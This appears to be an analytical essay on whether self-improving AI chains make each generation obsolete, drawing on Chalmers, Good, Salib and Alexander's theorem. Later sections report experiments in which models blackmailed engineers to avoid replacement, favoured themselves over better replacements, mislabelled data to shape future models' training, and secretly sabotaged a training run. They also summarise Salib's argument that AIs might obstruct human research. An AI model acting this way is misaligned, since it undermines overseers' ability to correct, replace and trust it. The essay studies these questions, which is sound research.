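Each machine may surpass the one before it, but the gains can shrink so quickly that the total improvement stays small. Chalmers recognised this problem, and gave the example of a 10% gain that leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. If that pattern continued, all the gains together would come to only about 21%, so the first machine would always have more than three-quarters of the ability of any later one.

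If the machines' abilities followed the table, none would reach an ability of 2, even if they became fast enough to produce infinitely many generations in a finite time. Chalmers discusses an example in which a machine takes two years to design a successor that works twice as fast. The next design takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, so there are infinitely many generations within four years.

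The last column of the table describes the same machines on a different scale, where the score doubles with every generation. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the AI researcher Marcus Hutter makes the same point about chess. If perfect play counts as 1, a program's ability can approach 1 without any explosion. If we replace each score I with 1/(1 − I), the scores go to infinity, although the programs play exactly as before. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible. Chalmers also acknowledges that an argument for an explosion that works on one scale will almost certainly fail on some other, so he limits his claim to scales that roughly match our ordinary judgements of intelligence.

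The same problem affects one of Thorstad's arguments. He cites research in which exponentially more computing power led to only linear gains in chess and Go ratings. But in these rating systems, a 400-point lead means expected odds of about ten to one. A program that gains 100 points a year improves linearly, while its odds of beating an unchanged opponent grow by almost 80% every year.

Whether a machine has been left far behind depends on what someone wants to use it for. Suppose three generations of a machine get 99%, 99.5% and 99.75% of the steps in a job right. For a one-step job, a user would hardly notice the difference. For a 200-step job in which any mistake ruins the result and mistakes occur independently, the machines succeed about 13%, 37% and 61% of the time, so the oldest is far behind the newest.

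### A chain that ends has a last machine

If a chain of machines ends, nothing in the chain surpasses its last machine. Premise 2 is therefore false for that machine, which has no successors to make it obsolete. A machine from a separate chain could still surpass it.

A chain must end if only finitely many different machines can be built with the matter and energy available. Each machine is better at design than all the machines before it, so no design can appear twice, and the better designs eventually run out. Chalmers accepts that the laws of physics would stop the process at some point, but he doubts that human intelligence is anywhere near the limit.

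A machine that only rewrites its own software may reach some limits sooner. In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Sebastian Benthall (2015) considers how such a machine could get better at prediction. It could make its calculations more accurate until they are perfect, and faster until it reaches the limits of its hardware. Benthall finds no similar limit on the benefit of better data, but the machine has to interact with the world to get it. Premise 2 is therefore more plausible for a machine that can acquire new hardware and data than for one that can only edit its own code.

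This is a much bigger problem for the obsolescence argument than for Chalmers. To keep his assumptions modest, he suggests requiring the proportionality thesis to hold for only a limited number of generations, such as 100, if that is enough to reach superintelligence. His conclusion holds even if the chain then stops. But the obsolescence argument is about every generation, and a chain of 100 machines shows at most that the first 99 are surpassed. The last machine could also be the most important, since it is the most capable and may remain in use the longest.

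A machine could be the last without anyone knowing it. If no successor has appeared, a better design may be impossible, or it may not have been found yet.

### From the design task to every other task

Premise 4 extends a result about designing machines to everything else that machines do. This would be easy to justify if a single scale of intelligence determined how well a machine did every task, because a better designer would then be more intelligent, and so better at everything.

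Many researchers doubt that there is such a scale. Some critics Chalmers mentions think there are many ways to evaluate a mind, none of which deserves to be called "intelligence". Others accept that people who are good at one kind of mental task tend to be good at others, but see no reason to expect the same of machines. The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that any measure people devised would be too centred on humans. Chalmers replied that such a measure would still capture something people care about. That may be enough to make an explosion important, but it does not show that a better designer is better at each particular task.

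Hutter does have a single measure, but it doesn't support premise 4 either. He defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. A machine's score is its average performance across those environments, with simpler ones counting for more. An average can rise while some of its components fall. If an old machine scores 60 at design and 90 at translation, and its successor scores 95 and 80, the successor is better at design and has a higher average but is worse at translation. Hutter's own example of a narrow ability is Deep Blue, which may have been the best chess player on Earth but could do nothing else.

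Some tasks also have a best possible performance. Hutter mentions tic-tac-toe, in which a perfect player never loses and no amount of intelligence can improve on that. Adding two numbers is another example. A successor can do such a task faster or at lower cost, but it can't get a better result than an old machine that already does the task perfectly.

Hutter's measure has an upper limit too, reached by a theoretical agent called AIXI, which no real computer could fully run. He concludes that an intelligence explosion may be impossible in the strict sense, though he doubts people are close to the limit.

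Chalmers argues for an explosion without assuming a single scale of intelligence. He starts with an ability G, such as programming, that amplifies itself because systems with more of it can create systems with proportionately more of it. H is some other ability that people care about. He needs only that a large enough increase in G always produces some increase in H, which he calls loose tracking. If G then keeps growing without limit, H will eventually pass any given level.

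Loose tracking allows H to fall from one generation to the next. H could go 3, 2, 5, 4, 7, 6 and so on while G rises steadily. Premise 4 is then false, because every second machine is worse at H than the one that built it. But each machine is still surpassed at H by a later one, so the obsolescence argument could use a weaker premise if the task has no best possible performance and design ability grows without limit. A chain that stops, or whose abilities approach 2 as in the table, does not meet these conditions.

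The better machine doesn't have to be in the main chain. Chalmers suggests that even if design ability doesn't correlate with some other ability, it may correlate with the ability to create systems that have that other ability. For example, a successor that translates badly could design a specialised translator that surpasses the old machine. This may be the best support for premise 4, although someone still has to want a better translator enough to have one made.

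Benthall points out that an intelligence explosion needs only the abilities involved in increasing intelligence. Machines could become vastly better at designing machines while an older model remained the best at some unrelated task.

Hutter also separates growth in speed, in the number of minds and in intelligence, any of which people might describe as an explosion. If all the extra computing power went into speeding up a simulated world, its inhabitants would think faster without becoming more intelligent. If it went into adding inhabitants, each one would still have only limited intelligence. A new AI model surpasses an old one only through the third kind of growth, when the model itself improves. Faster chips can run the old model too, so they surpass only the old chips, and a million copies of a model are all equally good.

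### From surpassed to not worth using

Premise 5 is false as it stands, because a better machine may cost too much, be unavailable, or be needed for other work. An informed user considers these factors, none of which appear in premises 1 to 4.

Suppose the machines in the table are as good at some task as they are at designing machines, and each costs twice as much to run as the one before. The third machine would then be 7% better at the task than the second, at twice the running cost. A user whose work the second machine already does well enough would keep it.

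Premise 5 is most plausible for contests. If two companies use AI systems to trade against each other, or one side uses a system to attack a network the other is defending, a small advantage may decide the result. Hutter suggests that among extremely capable agents, even a tiny difference in measured intelligence might matter a great deal for survival or power.

Chalmers describes a case of this kind in his reply to critics. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel had proposed an "AI Nanny", a system that would stop anyone from building more advanced AI until people understood the risks better. Chalmers thinks an AI Nanny would be harder to build than an ordinary system of the same intelligence. By the time the nanny reached some level n, there would probably be an ordinary system at level n + 1. The nanny would then be obsolete because it could not control the more capable system, even if that system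 were no good at the nanny's job.

Premise 5 is much weaker for tasks with a fixed standard, such as sorting post, where an old machine may already be accurate enough. But if the old machine remains in use because it is cheap, its successors could design an even cheaper one for the same task, like the more economical machine that Good imagined. Premise 5 would then hold wherever a cheaper design is possible and would save more than it costs to develop. Someone would have to establish this separately for each task.

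Old machines may also remain useful for building new ones. Magnus Vinding notes in *When Machines Improve Machines* that people build new tools with an enormous collection of existing ones, and that new tools tend to add to this collection. Some tools do fall out of use, as slide rules did when calculators became cheap. But a new machine can design better than any single older one and still work best with help from some of them.

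### Obsolescence without an explosion

Machines also become obsolete without an intelligence explosion. Chalmers observes that whenever people come up with a computational product, it is "soon afterwards obsolete", and he uses this to argue that people would soon improve on the first human-level AI. But the products he has in mind became obsolete through ordinary technological progress, with people in charge of the design.

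Diminishing returns can prevent an intelligence explosion without keeping old machines in use. Computer chips, for example, have improved enormously despite diminishing returns. According to Thorstad, the number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. By 2014, it took about eighteen times as much research effort as in 1971 to keep up the same rate of improvement. Ideas were becoming harder to find, as Thorstad expects for AI, but a chip from 1972 is obsolete for almost any computing task today.

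Slow progress can also make a machine obsolete. Suppose human engineers reduce the cost of doing a task by 5% a year. After 14 years, a new machine does the same work for less than half the original cost. If this continues, buying and running a new machine will eventually cost less than running the old one. The old machine is then obsolete for that task, although no machine has designed another and the rate of progress has never increased.

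An intelligence explosion would mainly change how quickly newer machines surpassed older ones. If the time between generations fell from a year to a week, a machine might be surpassed before it had earned back what it cost to build. Some machines might never do any work except designing their successors.

Evidence about obsolescence is therefore easy to confuse with evidence about an explosion. A company that retires its old models every year may simply be making steady progress. Showing that an intelligence explosion is unlikely also doesn't show that today's machines will still be worth using in ten years.

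### How much of the conclusion depends on each premise

Premise 5, that a surpassed machine is no longer worth using, matters most. Without it, the argument shows only that better machines exist, not that any machine is obsolete for any task, including design. The premise also most clearly needs rewriting, to account for costs and other uses for the same resources.

Premise 2 is that each machine builds a better designer. Without it, people may still build one machine that surpasses them, but nothing follows about its successors. Older machines could still become obsolete because people kept designing better ones, so the conclusion might be true for a different reason. If premise 2 holds for many generations and then fails, the conclusion still holds for every machine except the last.

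Without premise 4, which extends the argument from design to all other tasks, it follows only that every generation becomes obsolete as a designer of machines. The argument no longer applies to other tasks, such as translation or medicine. A partial version of premise 4 would restore the conclusion for each task where better designers, or the specialised machines they build, do better work.

Premise 1, that some machine surpasses its builders at design, matters least for the obsolescence argument, which is about what happens once a chain is running. If the premise is false, no chain will start, but it could still be true that a chain would make each of its generations obsolete.

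## Whether a machine would build its own replacement

Premise 2 of the obsolescence argument is that each machine builds a better one, not only that it could. If a machine can build a successor but never does, the chain ends with it.

### Good's selfish machine

Good noticed this problem in his 1962 essay, where he wrote that a selfish machine "might not wish to replace itself" by designing a much better one. In his 1965 paper, he mentioned a science fiction story in which a machine refused to design a better one because it did not want to lose its job.

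Both times he proposed letting the machine improve itself. In 1962 he suggested that it could become larger. In 1965 he wrote that it could gradually improve itself "out of all recognition", so even an egotistical machine need not hold up progress.

This answer works for a machine that wants to keep its position. An intelligence explosion could still happen, but there would be no older machine to become obsolete.

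The obsolescence argument concludes that every generation of machines becomes obsolete, which gives a machine that wants to stay in use a reason not to build the next generation. If a machine accepted that conclusion and therefore refused to build, premise 2 would be false for that machine.

A machine might aim to achieve some result rather than to keep its own position. It would then have reason to check whether its successor, or an improved version of itself, would still pursue that result.

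### Salib's argument

Many writers on AI risk expect an AI with almost any goal to improve itself, because a more capable AI is more likely to achieve the goal. *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014) adds that the AI will also try to keep its present goals as it improves. Similarly, few people would accept a brain implant that raised their intelligence if they knew it would make them want to kill their loved ones. The AI's two aims conflict if becoming more capable puts its goals at risk.

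Gans (2017), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, explored this conflict with an economic model. In the model, an AI whose only goal is to make paper clips may decide not to develop a more powerful AI, because it would have the same trouble controlling that AI as people have controlling theirs. The law professor Peter Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, objected that the model depends on the debatable assumptions that the AI can improve only by creating specialised systems for gaining power and that it cannot work out how to control them.

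Salib makes a more general argument, which starts from the usual reasons for thinking that advanced AI is dangerous to people:

1. A very capable system can have almost any goal, so a successor may not share its builder's goals.
2. Whatever its goals are, the successor has reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off, which can bring it into conflict with its builder.
3. The builder has no reliable way to align the successor, that is, to make it share the builder's goals.
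4. The builder therefore has reason not to build a more capable successor until it can align one.

Salib notes that words like "want" and "fear" can be metaphors here. The argument requires only that the AI acts as if it had such attitudes.

In his example, an AI that makes paper clips builds a more powerful AI to collect steel, and the new AI starts dismantling the hardware its builder runs on. Giving the successor the same goal may not help. If each AI counts only the paper clips it makes itself, the builder has created a stronger competitor for the same metal.

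The strength of this reason depends on how likely the successor is to share the builder's goal. Suppose a builder can make 10 tonnes of paper clips, and its successor will make 100 tonnes if it shares the goal and none if it doesn't. Building the successor increases the expected output if the chance of a shared goal is more than 10%. If the successor would make only 11 tonnes, that chance has to be more than about 91%. Salib's argument is weakest for a builder that expects people to switch it off soon anyway, because then even a small chance of a shared goal is better than nothing.

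### Why self-modification may not help

Salib argues that an AI that modifies itself faces the same problem as one that builds a new machine. He considers an AI that gives its improved version the same objective function, the formula that scores an AI's behaviour during training, so that the two versions would not compete for separate scores. But an AI may not pursue what its objective function measures. It may learn a different goal that happened to earn high scores in training, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation.

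Salib cites an experiment in which researchers rewarded an AI for opening locked chests. Each chest needed a key, and in training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. The researchers then gave the AI twice as many keys as chests. It still collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half were useless.

An AI that earned its scores by bending metal into paper clips might come to value the bending itself. If it retrains itself, the new version may discover that casting is faster and come to value casting instead. The new version scores better on the objective function, but by the old version's values it wastes metal. The old version cannot simply copy its real goal into the new one, because that goal is spread over billions of parameters that nobody knows how to interpret.

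This objection also applies to Good's gradual improvement. If each step has a 95% chance of leaving the goal intact, and the steps are independent, the goal has only about a 60% chance of surviving ten steps. A cautious AI could keep its original version in charge while it tested a modified copy. But it would still have to detect a changed goal from the copy's behaviour, which is hard if the copy behaves differently after the tests.

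### Faster hardware and more copies

Some improvements do not involve retraining. An AI could run on faster chips, or run many copies of itself, without changing its weights.

Salib answers that if an AI's goal refers to itself, such as maximising the metal that this particular AI bends, then each copy is a competitor. He adds that large groups can behave in ways that none of their members intended, as companies and governments do. He accepts that better hardware is a relatively low-risk improvement, but he thinks it might require conspicuous projects such as building a chip factory, and that a very large increase in speed could change an AI's priorities.

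These answers show that there is some risk, but they don't give an AI much reason to avoid modest improvements of this kind. It could delete each copy after a single task, and renting more chips is much less conspicuous than building a factory. However, faster chips and extra copies don't produce a better model than the old one. That usually requires changing the weights or training new ones, and Salib's argument is strongest for those changes.

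### A builder that can align its successor

Salib's reason for restraint no longer applies once a builder knows how to align its successor. He acknowledges this, and adds that a builder might gladly accept replacement by a system that fully shared its priorities. How long the restraint lasts therefore depends on the order in which AI systems learn to recognise the risk, improve AI, and align the improved AI.

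He thinks AI systems will most likely become able to understand the risk first, then to improve on the best existing AI, and then to solve alignment. Most people can already do the first, only a few can do the second, and nobody has done the third. He also argues that an AI has to understand what goals are before it can deliberately improve itself, and that there are many more ways to build a capable AI than to build one that is both capable and aligned. He therefore predicts that progress will level off when AI reaches roughly human ability, at least if the AI systems have any influence over it. This pause would end when a builder solved alignment.

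*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, part of the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the dangers of advanced AI, argues against Salib that AI systems will probably improve themselves once they can. It accepts that current systems do not understand their own weights well enough to do so. But a future AI might learn to edit its weights, or might design a different kind of AI that is easier to understand. Either would remove the obstacle that Salib relies on. Both sides expect an AI to protect its goals, but they disagree about whether an AI that can improve itself will have to wait long before it can do so safely.

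An AI also needs to align its successor only with its own goals, not with human ones. This may be easier for an AI with a simple goal than for one with complicated goals, so the AI systems that care least about people could be the first to build their own replacements.

### Builders that go ahead anyway

Refusing to build a successor protects a machine from obsolescence only if everyone else refuses too. If 100 AI systems are able to build a successor and 99 refuse, the next generation will come from the remaining one, which may not care what its successor does or may wrongly believe that it has solved alignment. The other 99 will still be surpassed.

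Salib thinks AI systems might manage this better than people do. They might be able to show each other their code or predict what an exact copy of themselves would decide, and there may be very few of them at first. He recognises that people could undermine any such agreement by continuing to build new systems. AI systems might then try to obstruct human research, and he notes an extra motive for doing so, which is that people tend to stop running old models once they have better ones.

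Today, developers decide whether to build a successor, even where their current models write much of the code. Salib's argument excludes AI tools that have no awareness of their own goals. People could use such tools to improve AI without the tools considering the consequences. If a more sophisticated model refused to help, its developer could retrain it, use another model or have people do the work. Reluctance could stop the chain of successors only if people depended on the reluctant machines, so its importance depends on how far AI systems can build successors without people.

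### Experiments with models that face replacement

Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment* placed models from several companies in fictional workplaces where a harmful act would help them reach a goal or avoid being shut down. Some models resorted to blackmail. Anthropic's earlier *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 described a similar test, in which researchers told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals and let it discover that an engineer was about to replace it. According to a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, the model attempted blackmail in 84% of runs even when the replacement was more capable and shared its values. It did so more often when the test implied that the replacement had different values.

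We would expect that increase from Salib's argument. But a machine that cared only about its goals should have objected little to a more capable successor that shared its values, so the 84% result is closer to how Good's selfish machine would behave.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation. It concludes that the safety training of the Claude 4 models consisted mostly of ordinary conversations and did not prepare them to act on their own. Kutasov and colleagues think the model treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as it had learned that AI characters behave, probably from science fiction. In one experiment, training a model on documents about the character Anthropic wants Claude to have and on stories about well-behaved AI systems reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Anthropic reports that every Claude model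 since Haiku 4.5 has never resorted to blackmail in this evaluation, whereas Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of runs. So the behaviour was not an unavoidable result of having goals. However, Kutasov and colleagues also found that training on scenarios very similar to a test can improve the test results without improving behaviour elsewhere.

In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) asked models for advice instead of giving them an opportunity to do harm. They gave 23 models 1,000 scenarios in which a company could replace its AI system with one that scored up to five percentage points better on average. Each model considered every scenario twice, once as the system in use and once as the proposed replacement. The researchers counted how often a model recommended keeping the old system when it was that system but switching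 when it was the replacement, which a model judging only by the evidence would never do.

The rate was above 40% for 13 of the 23 models, and ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4 Fast. It fell as the replacement's advantage grew. Models may partly have been arguing for whichever side the prompt assigned them. Comparisons with a neutral role suggested that, in the most biased models, most of the inconsistency arose in the role of the system facing replacement.

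Describing the replacement as a fine-tuned version of the old system reduced the rate from 77% to 68% in one Qwen model, and from 33% to 17% in a version trained to reason at length. In a separate test with real benchmark results, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted replacement by Gemini 3 Pro in 89% of trials but by Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27%, although both had better results than it did. The models were therefore less resistant to a newer model in the same family, which is the kind of successor a developer usually builds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted almost any replacement, including some with lower scores, so its low rate may show deference rather than good judgement.

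### Experiments in which models influence a successor

*The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) came closest to testing Good's problem. Hao and Ho trained versions of five open-weight models on 1,200 short dialogues about what the model means by "I". One version of each model learned that it was its weights, another that it was its goal, and so on. The dialogues did not mention any preferences or intentions.

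In one scenario, someone proposed shutting the model down, deleting its weights and giving its work to an equally suitable substitute. In another, the model had developed a much more capable successor on its operator's instructions and would retire once the successor was in use. The model had to choose whether the successor would be a continuation of itself, take orders from it, or follow the operator. The table shows the five models' average results.

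| What "I" refers to | Accepts an identical substitute | Accepts an unrelated substitute | Makes the successor its continuation | Has the successor follow the operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special training | 47% | 58% | 4% | 96% |
| The model's weights | 74% | 18% | 11% | 85% |
| Its model family | 74% | 28% | 48% | 43% |
| Its goal | 95% | 52% | 44% | 46% |
| Its preferences | 84% | 13% | 43% | 41% |
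| The running process | 11% | 5% | 10% | 86% |

Models that weren't trained to identify with their family, goal or preferences almost always made the successor follow the operator. Models with that training made it a continuation of themselves almost half the time. I. J. Good distinguished improving oneself from building a replacement, but for a model that identifies with its whole family, building a successor could count as improving itself.

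The models gave single answers to multiple-choice questions about imaginary situations, and they had no tools to act with. The successor already existed in these situations, so refusing to build it was not an option.

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, studied models that could influence the training of later ones. They asked models to label records of an AI refusing instructions on ethical grounds, and said that correct labels would be used to discourage such refusals in future models. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 86% of the time. When the researchers said that correct labels would instead encourage such refusals, the rate fell to 17%. Stricter labelling rules reduced the 86% rate to 7%, mostly because the model declined to give a label. Four models from other companies gave wrong labels between 1% and 14% of the time under the original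 instructions, but the researchers had chosen cases that Claude models tend to consider morally important.

In a different simulation by Lynch and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with a training run in 11 of 20 trials. It had objected that the run would remove an ability from the model being trained. In 12 of the 20 trials, it remarked that it might be in a test. In both experiments, models tried to control what later models would be like rather than to prevent a more capable model from existing.

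None of these experiments tests whether a model is reluctant to build a successor. A direct test would give a model real engineering work on a more capable system and allow it to decline. Researchers could tell the model in some trials that the new system would replace it, and in others that the system would replace an unrelated product, then compare how often the model declined and how good its work was. They could also vary whether the new system would share the model's goals. Good's selfish machine would hold back whenever it was the one to be replaced, but a machine that followed Salib's reasoning would work willingly if it was confident that the new system would share its goals.

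## Mathematical results on chains of machines that build machines

Premise 2 of the obsolescence argument, that each machine builds a better designer than itself, requires machines to be able to do this as well as willing. It would fail if a machine could only build something inferior to itself. Mathematicians have shown how a machine can build one more complex than itself. They have also shown that, under certain assumptions, a builder always ranks above what it builds. Other work models how quickly successive machines could follow one another, which determines how long each machine stays ahead.

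### Von Neumann's minimum level of complexity

Complex organisms descend from much simpler ones, which is a counterexample to the idea that a builder must be more complicated than what it builds. The idea does fit machine tools, which are more complicated than the parts they make. The argument for it is that a machine that builds another needs a full description of it, plus the equipment to carry out the work. If that made every builder the more complicated of the two, each machine in a chain would be simpler than the one that built it.

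In a 1948 lecture, *The general and logical theory of automata*, the mathematician John von Neumann described how a machine could avoid running down. He imagined a reservoir in which about a dozen kinds of elementary part float in large numbers, and a machine made of three components:

1. A constructor reads an instruction that describes some machine, and builds that machine from the floating parts.
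2. A copier duplicates any instruction.
3. A controller makes the constructor build the machine and the copier duplicate the instruction, then puts the copy into the new machine and releases it.

If the instruction describes these three components, the machine builds a copy of itself, including the instruction. This is not circular, because a designer can specify the three components before writing the instruction, and adding the instruction does not change them.

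The constructor can also build machines larger and more complex than itself. Von Neumann saw nothing mysterious in this, because the extra complexity is already in the instruction. He compared the instruction to a gene. If the instruction describes the original machine plus some other device, the machine reproduces itself and also makes the device. A random change to the part of the instruction that describes the device leaves the machine able to reproduce, but its descendants make a different device.

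Von Neumann concluded that below a minimum level of complexity, machines can probably build only simpler machines, while above it they can reproduce themselves or build "higher entities". He later guessed that the minimum was in the millions of parts. But he had no exact definition of complexity, so this threshold is a conjecture supported by an example rather than a theorem.

The example answers one objection to premise 2 but does not establish the premise. Like a factory, von Neumann's constructor can build a better machine if it receives the plans for one. Designing that machine means writing the plans. Copying old plans adds nothing to them, von Neumann expected random changes to them to usually be lethal, and longer plans may describe a worse machine.

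### Programs that print programs of their own kind

Samuel Alexander, of the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission, studied machines that do write the plans. He proved a theorem about them in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019) and explained it less formally in *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law* (2020).

Alexander wanted a simple mathematical substitute for an AI that can write AIs, which can write AIs in turn. He needed a kind of program that prints only programs of the same kind. A program that prints programs is not enough, because the programs it prints may be unable to print any others. A program that prints program-printing programs has the same problem one step later.

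He defined it as the smallest collection of programs in which a program belongs exactly when everything it prints belongs. The simplest member stops at once without printing anything, so it belongs because it prints nothing outside the collection. A program that prints only this one also belongs, and so does a program that prints only that second program. Because the collection is the smallest possible, it excludes any program that the rule does not require, such as one that prints only itself.

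Each member has an ordinal. The ordinals begin with the counting numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and continue past them to ω, the first infinite ordinal, followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and many more. A program's ordinal is the smallest one greater than the ordinals of everything it prints.

| Program | What it prints | Ordinal |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Nothing | 0 |
| Print "Stop" | The program with ordinal 0 | 1 |
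| Print the program with ordinal 1 | The program with ordinal 1 | 2 |
| Start with "Stop", then keep printing a program that prints the last one | The programs with ordinals 0, 1, 2 and so on, forever | ω |
| Print the program with ordinal ω | The program with ordinal ω | ω + 1 |

Adding one more "print" at a time never reaches ω. To reach it, a programmer has to notice the pattern and write a loop that continues it. Alexander conjectures that each later jump of this kind takes more intelligence than the ones before. He therefore scores a machine by the smallest ordinal greater than the ordinal of every program it knows to be in the collection. A machine that knew only that the first three programs in the table were in the collection would score 3. One that also knew the loop was in it, but knew this of no program with a higher ordinal, would score ω + 1.

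This measures mathematical knowledge. Alexander accepts that a machine could be good at solving problems but poor at ordinals, and that "mathematical-knowledge-level" might be a better name than "intelligence".

### Why the builder ranks above its successor

The theorem is about idealised machines, which know every logical consequence of what they know and have unlimited time. A machine is truthful if everything it knows is true. Suppose a truthful builder creates a truthful successor, and knows both the successor's code and the fact that it is truthful. Alexander proved that the builder then has the higher score. His informal proof has five steps:

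1. Imagine ordering the successor to spend eternity listing programs that it knows to belong to the collection.
2. The builder knows the successor's code, so it can write a program, P, that prints the same list. It can do this by pasting the code into a simulator, and it never has to run the result.
3. The builder knows that the successor is truthful, so it knows that every program on the list belongs. P prints only members of the collection, so the builder knows that P belongs too.
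4. P's ordinal is the smallest one greater than all the ordinals on the list, which is the successor's score.
5. The builder therefore knows of a member whose ordinal equals the successor's score, so its own score must be higher.

For instance, if the successor could list only the first three programs in the table, its score would be 3. P would print those three programs, so P's ordinal would also be 3. The builder can list P, so its score would be at least 4.

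The same proof covers a machine that rewrites itself, if it knows the new version's code and truthfulness in advance. Choosing the design at random does not avoid the conclusion. If the builder knows that the new machine will be truthful whichever design it picks, it must know that every possible design is truthful, so it ranks above all of them.

A machine can't avoid this limit by making an exact copy of itself, even though the copy would have the same score. Alexander points to earlier results showing that an idealised truthful machine can't know both its own code and its own truthfulness. If it knows its code, it can print the copy, but it can't know that the copy is truthful.

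A chain of machines can be endless even if the score falls with every generation, since fractions can fall forever, as in 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If the scores are ordinals, the chain must end, though it may be arbitrarily long. For example, a chain that starts at ω must drop to a finite number at the next step. If that number is a million, at most a million more steps can follow.

Alexander also proved a version of this conclusion that does not mention scores, so critics who reject the scoring system still have to accept it. It states that there is no infinite sequence of such machines in which each one knows the next one's code and knows that it is truthful. He argues that a machine that designs another would presumably know the other's code and would want it to hold no false mathematical beliefs. He concludes that an intelligence explosion is "not a foregone conclusion" even if people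 build very advanced AI.

### How a chain can get around the theorem

Two builders can avoid the theorem's limit if each writes part of the successor's code and keeps that part secret from the other. If they trust each other, both can trust the successor, but neither knows its full code, so neither can write the program P. The successor may then rank above both.

Alexander compares this with the Knight-Darwin Law, the biological principle that no line of organisms can continue forever through single-parent reproduction alone. He adds that the two builders need separate origins. If a single ancestor created both, and could work out the successor's code and truthfulness from theirs, the successor would still rank below that ancestor, which would gain nothing in the long run by having the two collaborate.

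In practice, the assumption about truthfulness fails more easily than the assumption about code. A developer has all the weights of a model it has trained, but cannot know that the model will never accept a false mathematical statement. Tests can provide evidence about this, but not the certainty that the proof needs. The theorem therefore allows a truthful builder to make a truthful successor that ranks at least as high as itself, but only if the builder lacks either the successor's full code or certain knowledge that the successor is truthful.

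A successor with a lower score may also be more useful than its builder, because the score does not depend on speed. Alexander notes that the successor may run faster and do better in situations that need a quick response. It may even be so fast that its builder could never simulate it in practice. If the builder would need a thousand years to prove a result that its successor proves in a day, an informed user who wants the proof would choose the successor, even though the builder knows everything the successor knows and more.

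In a chain that meets Alexander's assumptions, the first machine would always have the highest score but could still be obsolete for almost every task. Premise 4, that a better designer is better at every other task, would be false for the task of naming large ordinals with unlimited time, which no user has. The theorem also allows a chain of any finite length, and Chalmers's argument needed only about 100 generations.

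### Trusting a successor that reasons by proof

A related problem affects machines that act only when they can prove that an action will achieve their goal. As *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied a chain of such machines in 2013. Before building a successor, each machine has to prove that doing so will achieve the goal. To do this, it has to show that whatever the successor proves will be true. It can't check the successor's future actions one by one, because a better machine should find solutions that its builder would not think of.

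Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, limits what a machine can prove about its successors. The theorem applies to formal systems that can express facts about their own proofs. Such a system can prove "if S has a proof in this system, then S is true" only when it can already prove the statement S. If it proved this for every statement, it would also prove false ones, such as 0 = 1. A machine that reasons within the system therefore can't prove that the system is reliable in general, either for itself or for a successor that uses the same system. It could prove that a successor with a weaker system is reliable, but then each generation would be able to prove less than the one before. Researchers call this problem the Löbian obstacle.

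The obstacle also applies to a machine that rewrites its own code. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) observes that such a machine cannot even confirm that its reasoning before the change was sound. Remedies it discusses include letting the new machine prove theorems but not act on them, and restricting which parts of its code a machine may rewrite. A successor allowed only to prove theorems would not displace its builder, which would still make all the decisions.

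Later work instead changes how the agents reason. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once agents can reason about themselves, and offers two new logics that avoid the problem. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that Löb's theorem does not hold for reasoning with probabilities. They prove that an agent that reasons this way never strictly prefers a plan that involves modifying itself, provided that its success depends only on its outward behaviour and it chooses its whole plan at once. Any such plan can be matched by an equally good one in which the agent behaves the same way without the modification.

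Demski and colleagues do not find this result very satisfying. A realistic agent can't choose its whole plan in advance, and a builder needs grounds for trusting a successor whose decisions it cannot predict. The modifications in their model also change only what the agent does in particular situations, so the result does not cover a successor that thinks better than its builder. Fallenstein and Soares address that harder problem in *Vingean Reflection*, where they ask how an agent could reason reliably about future versions far more intelligent than itself.

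The Löbian obstacle would stop a chain whose builders insisted on proof, as a very cautious builder of the kind Salib describes might. However, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* points out that AI's recent successes came after researchers moved from logic to statistical learning. Developers now use tests to decide whether a new model is good enough, so the lack of a proof does not stop them.

### Growth that feeds on itself

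Neither Alexander's theorem nor the Löbian obstacle has anything to do with speed. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, published in August 2026, Ord asks how fast a chain could improve. He begins with an equation that several earlier models use:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is a measure of ability, dA/dt is the rate at which it grows, and k is a constant that sets the pace. The exponent r determines how strongly present ability affects further growth. If r is 0, ability grows by the same amount each year. If r is 1, it grows exponentially. If r is greater than 1, it goes to infinity at a definite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. For example, if r is 2, k is 1 and ability starts at 1, then ability after t years is 1/(1 − t). It reaches 2 after six months and 10 after about eleven months, and it grows without limit as t approaches one year.

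In economic models, r depends on how much extra research labour speeds up progress (λ) and how quickly progress makes the remaining ideas harder to find (β). Extra labour speeds up progress less than proportionally because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. When the supply of computing power is fixed, r = 1 + λ − β. With λ at 0.6, r is 1.2 if β is 0.4, but only 0.8 if β is 0.8.

These models describe growth in efficiency, the amount of AI work that a given amount of computing power can do. Ord therefore prefers to call the result an efficiency explosion or a labour explosion. Such an explosion would make many old AI models obsolete, even if their successors were no more intelligent.

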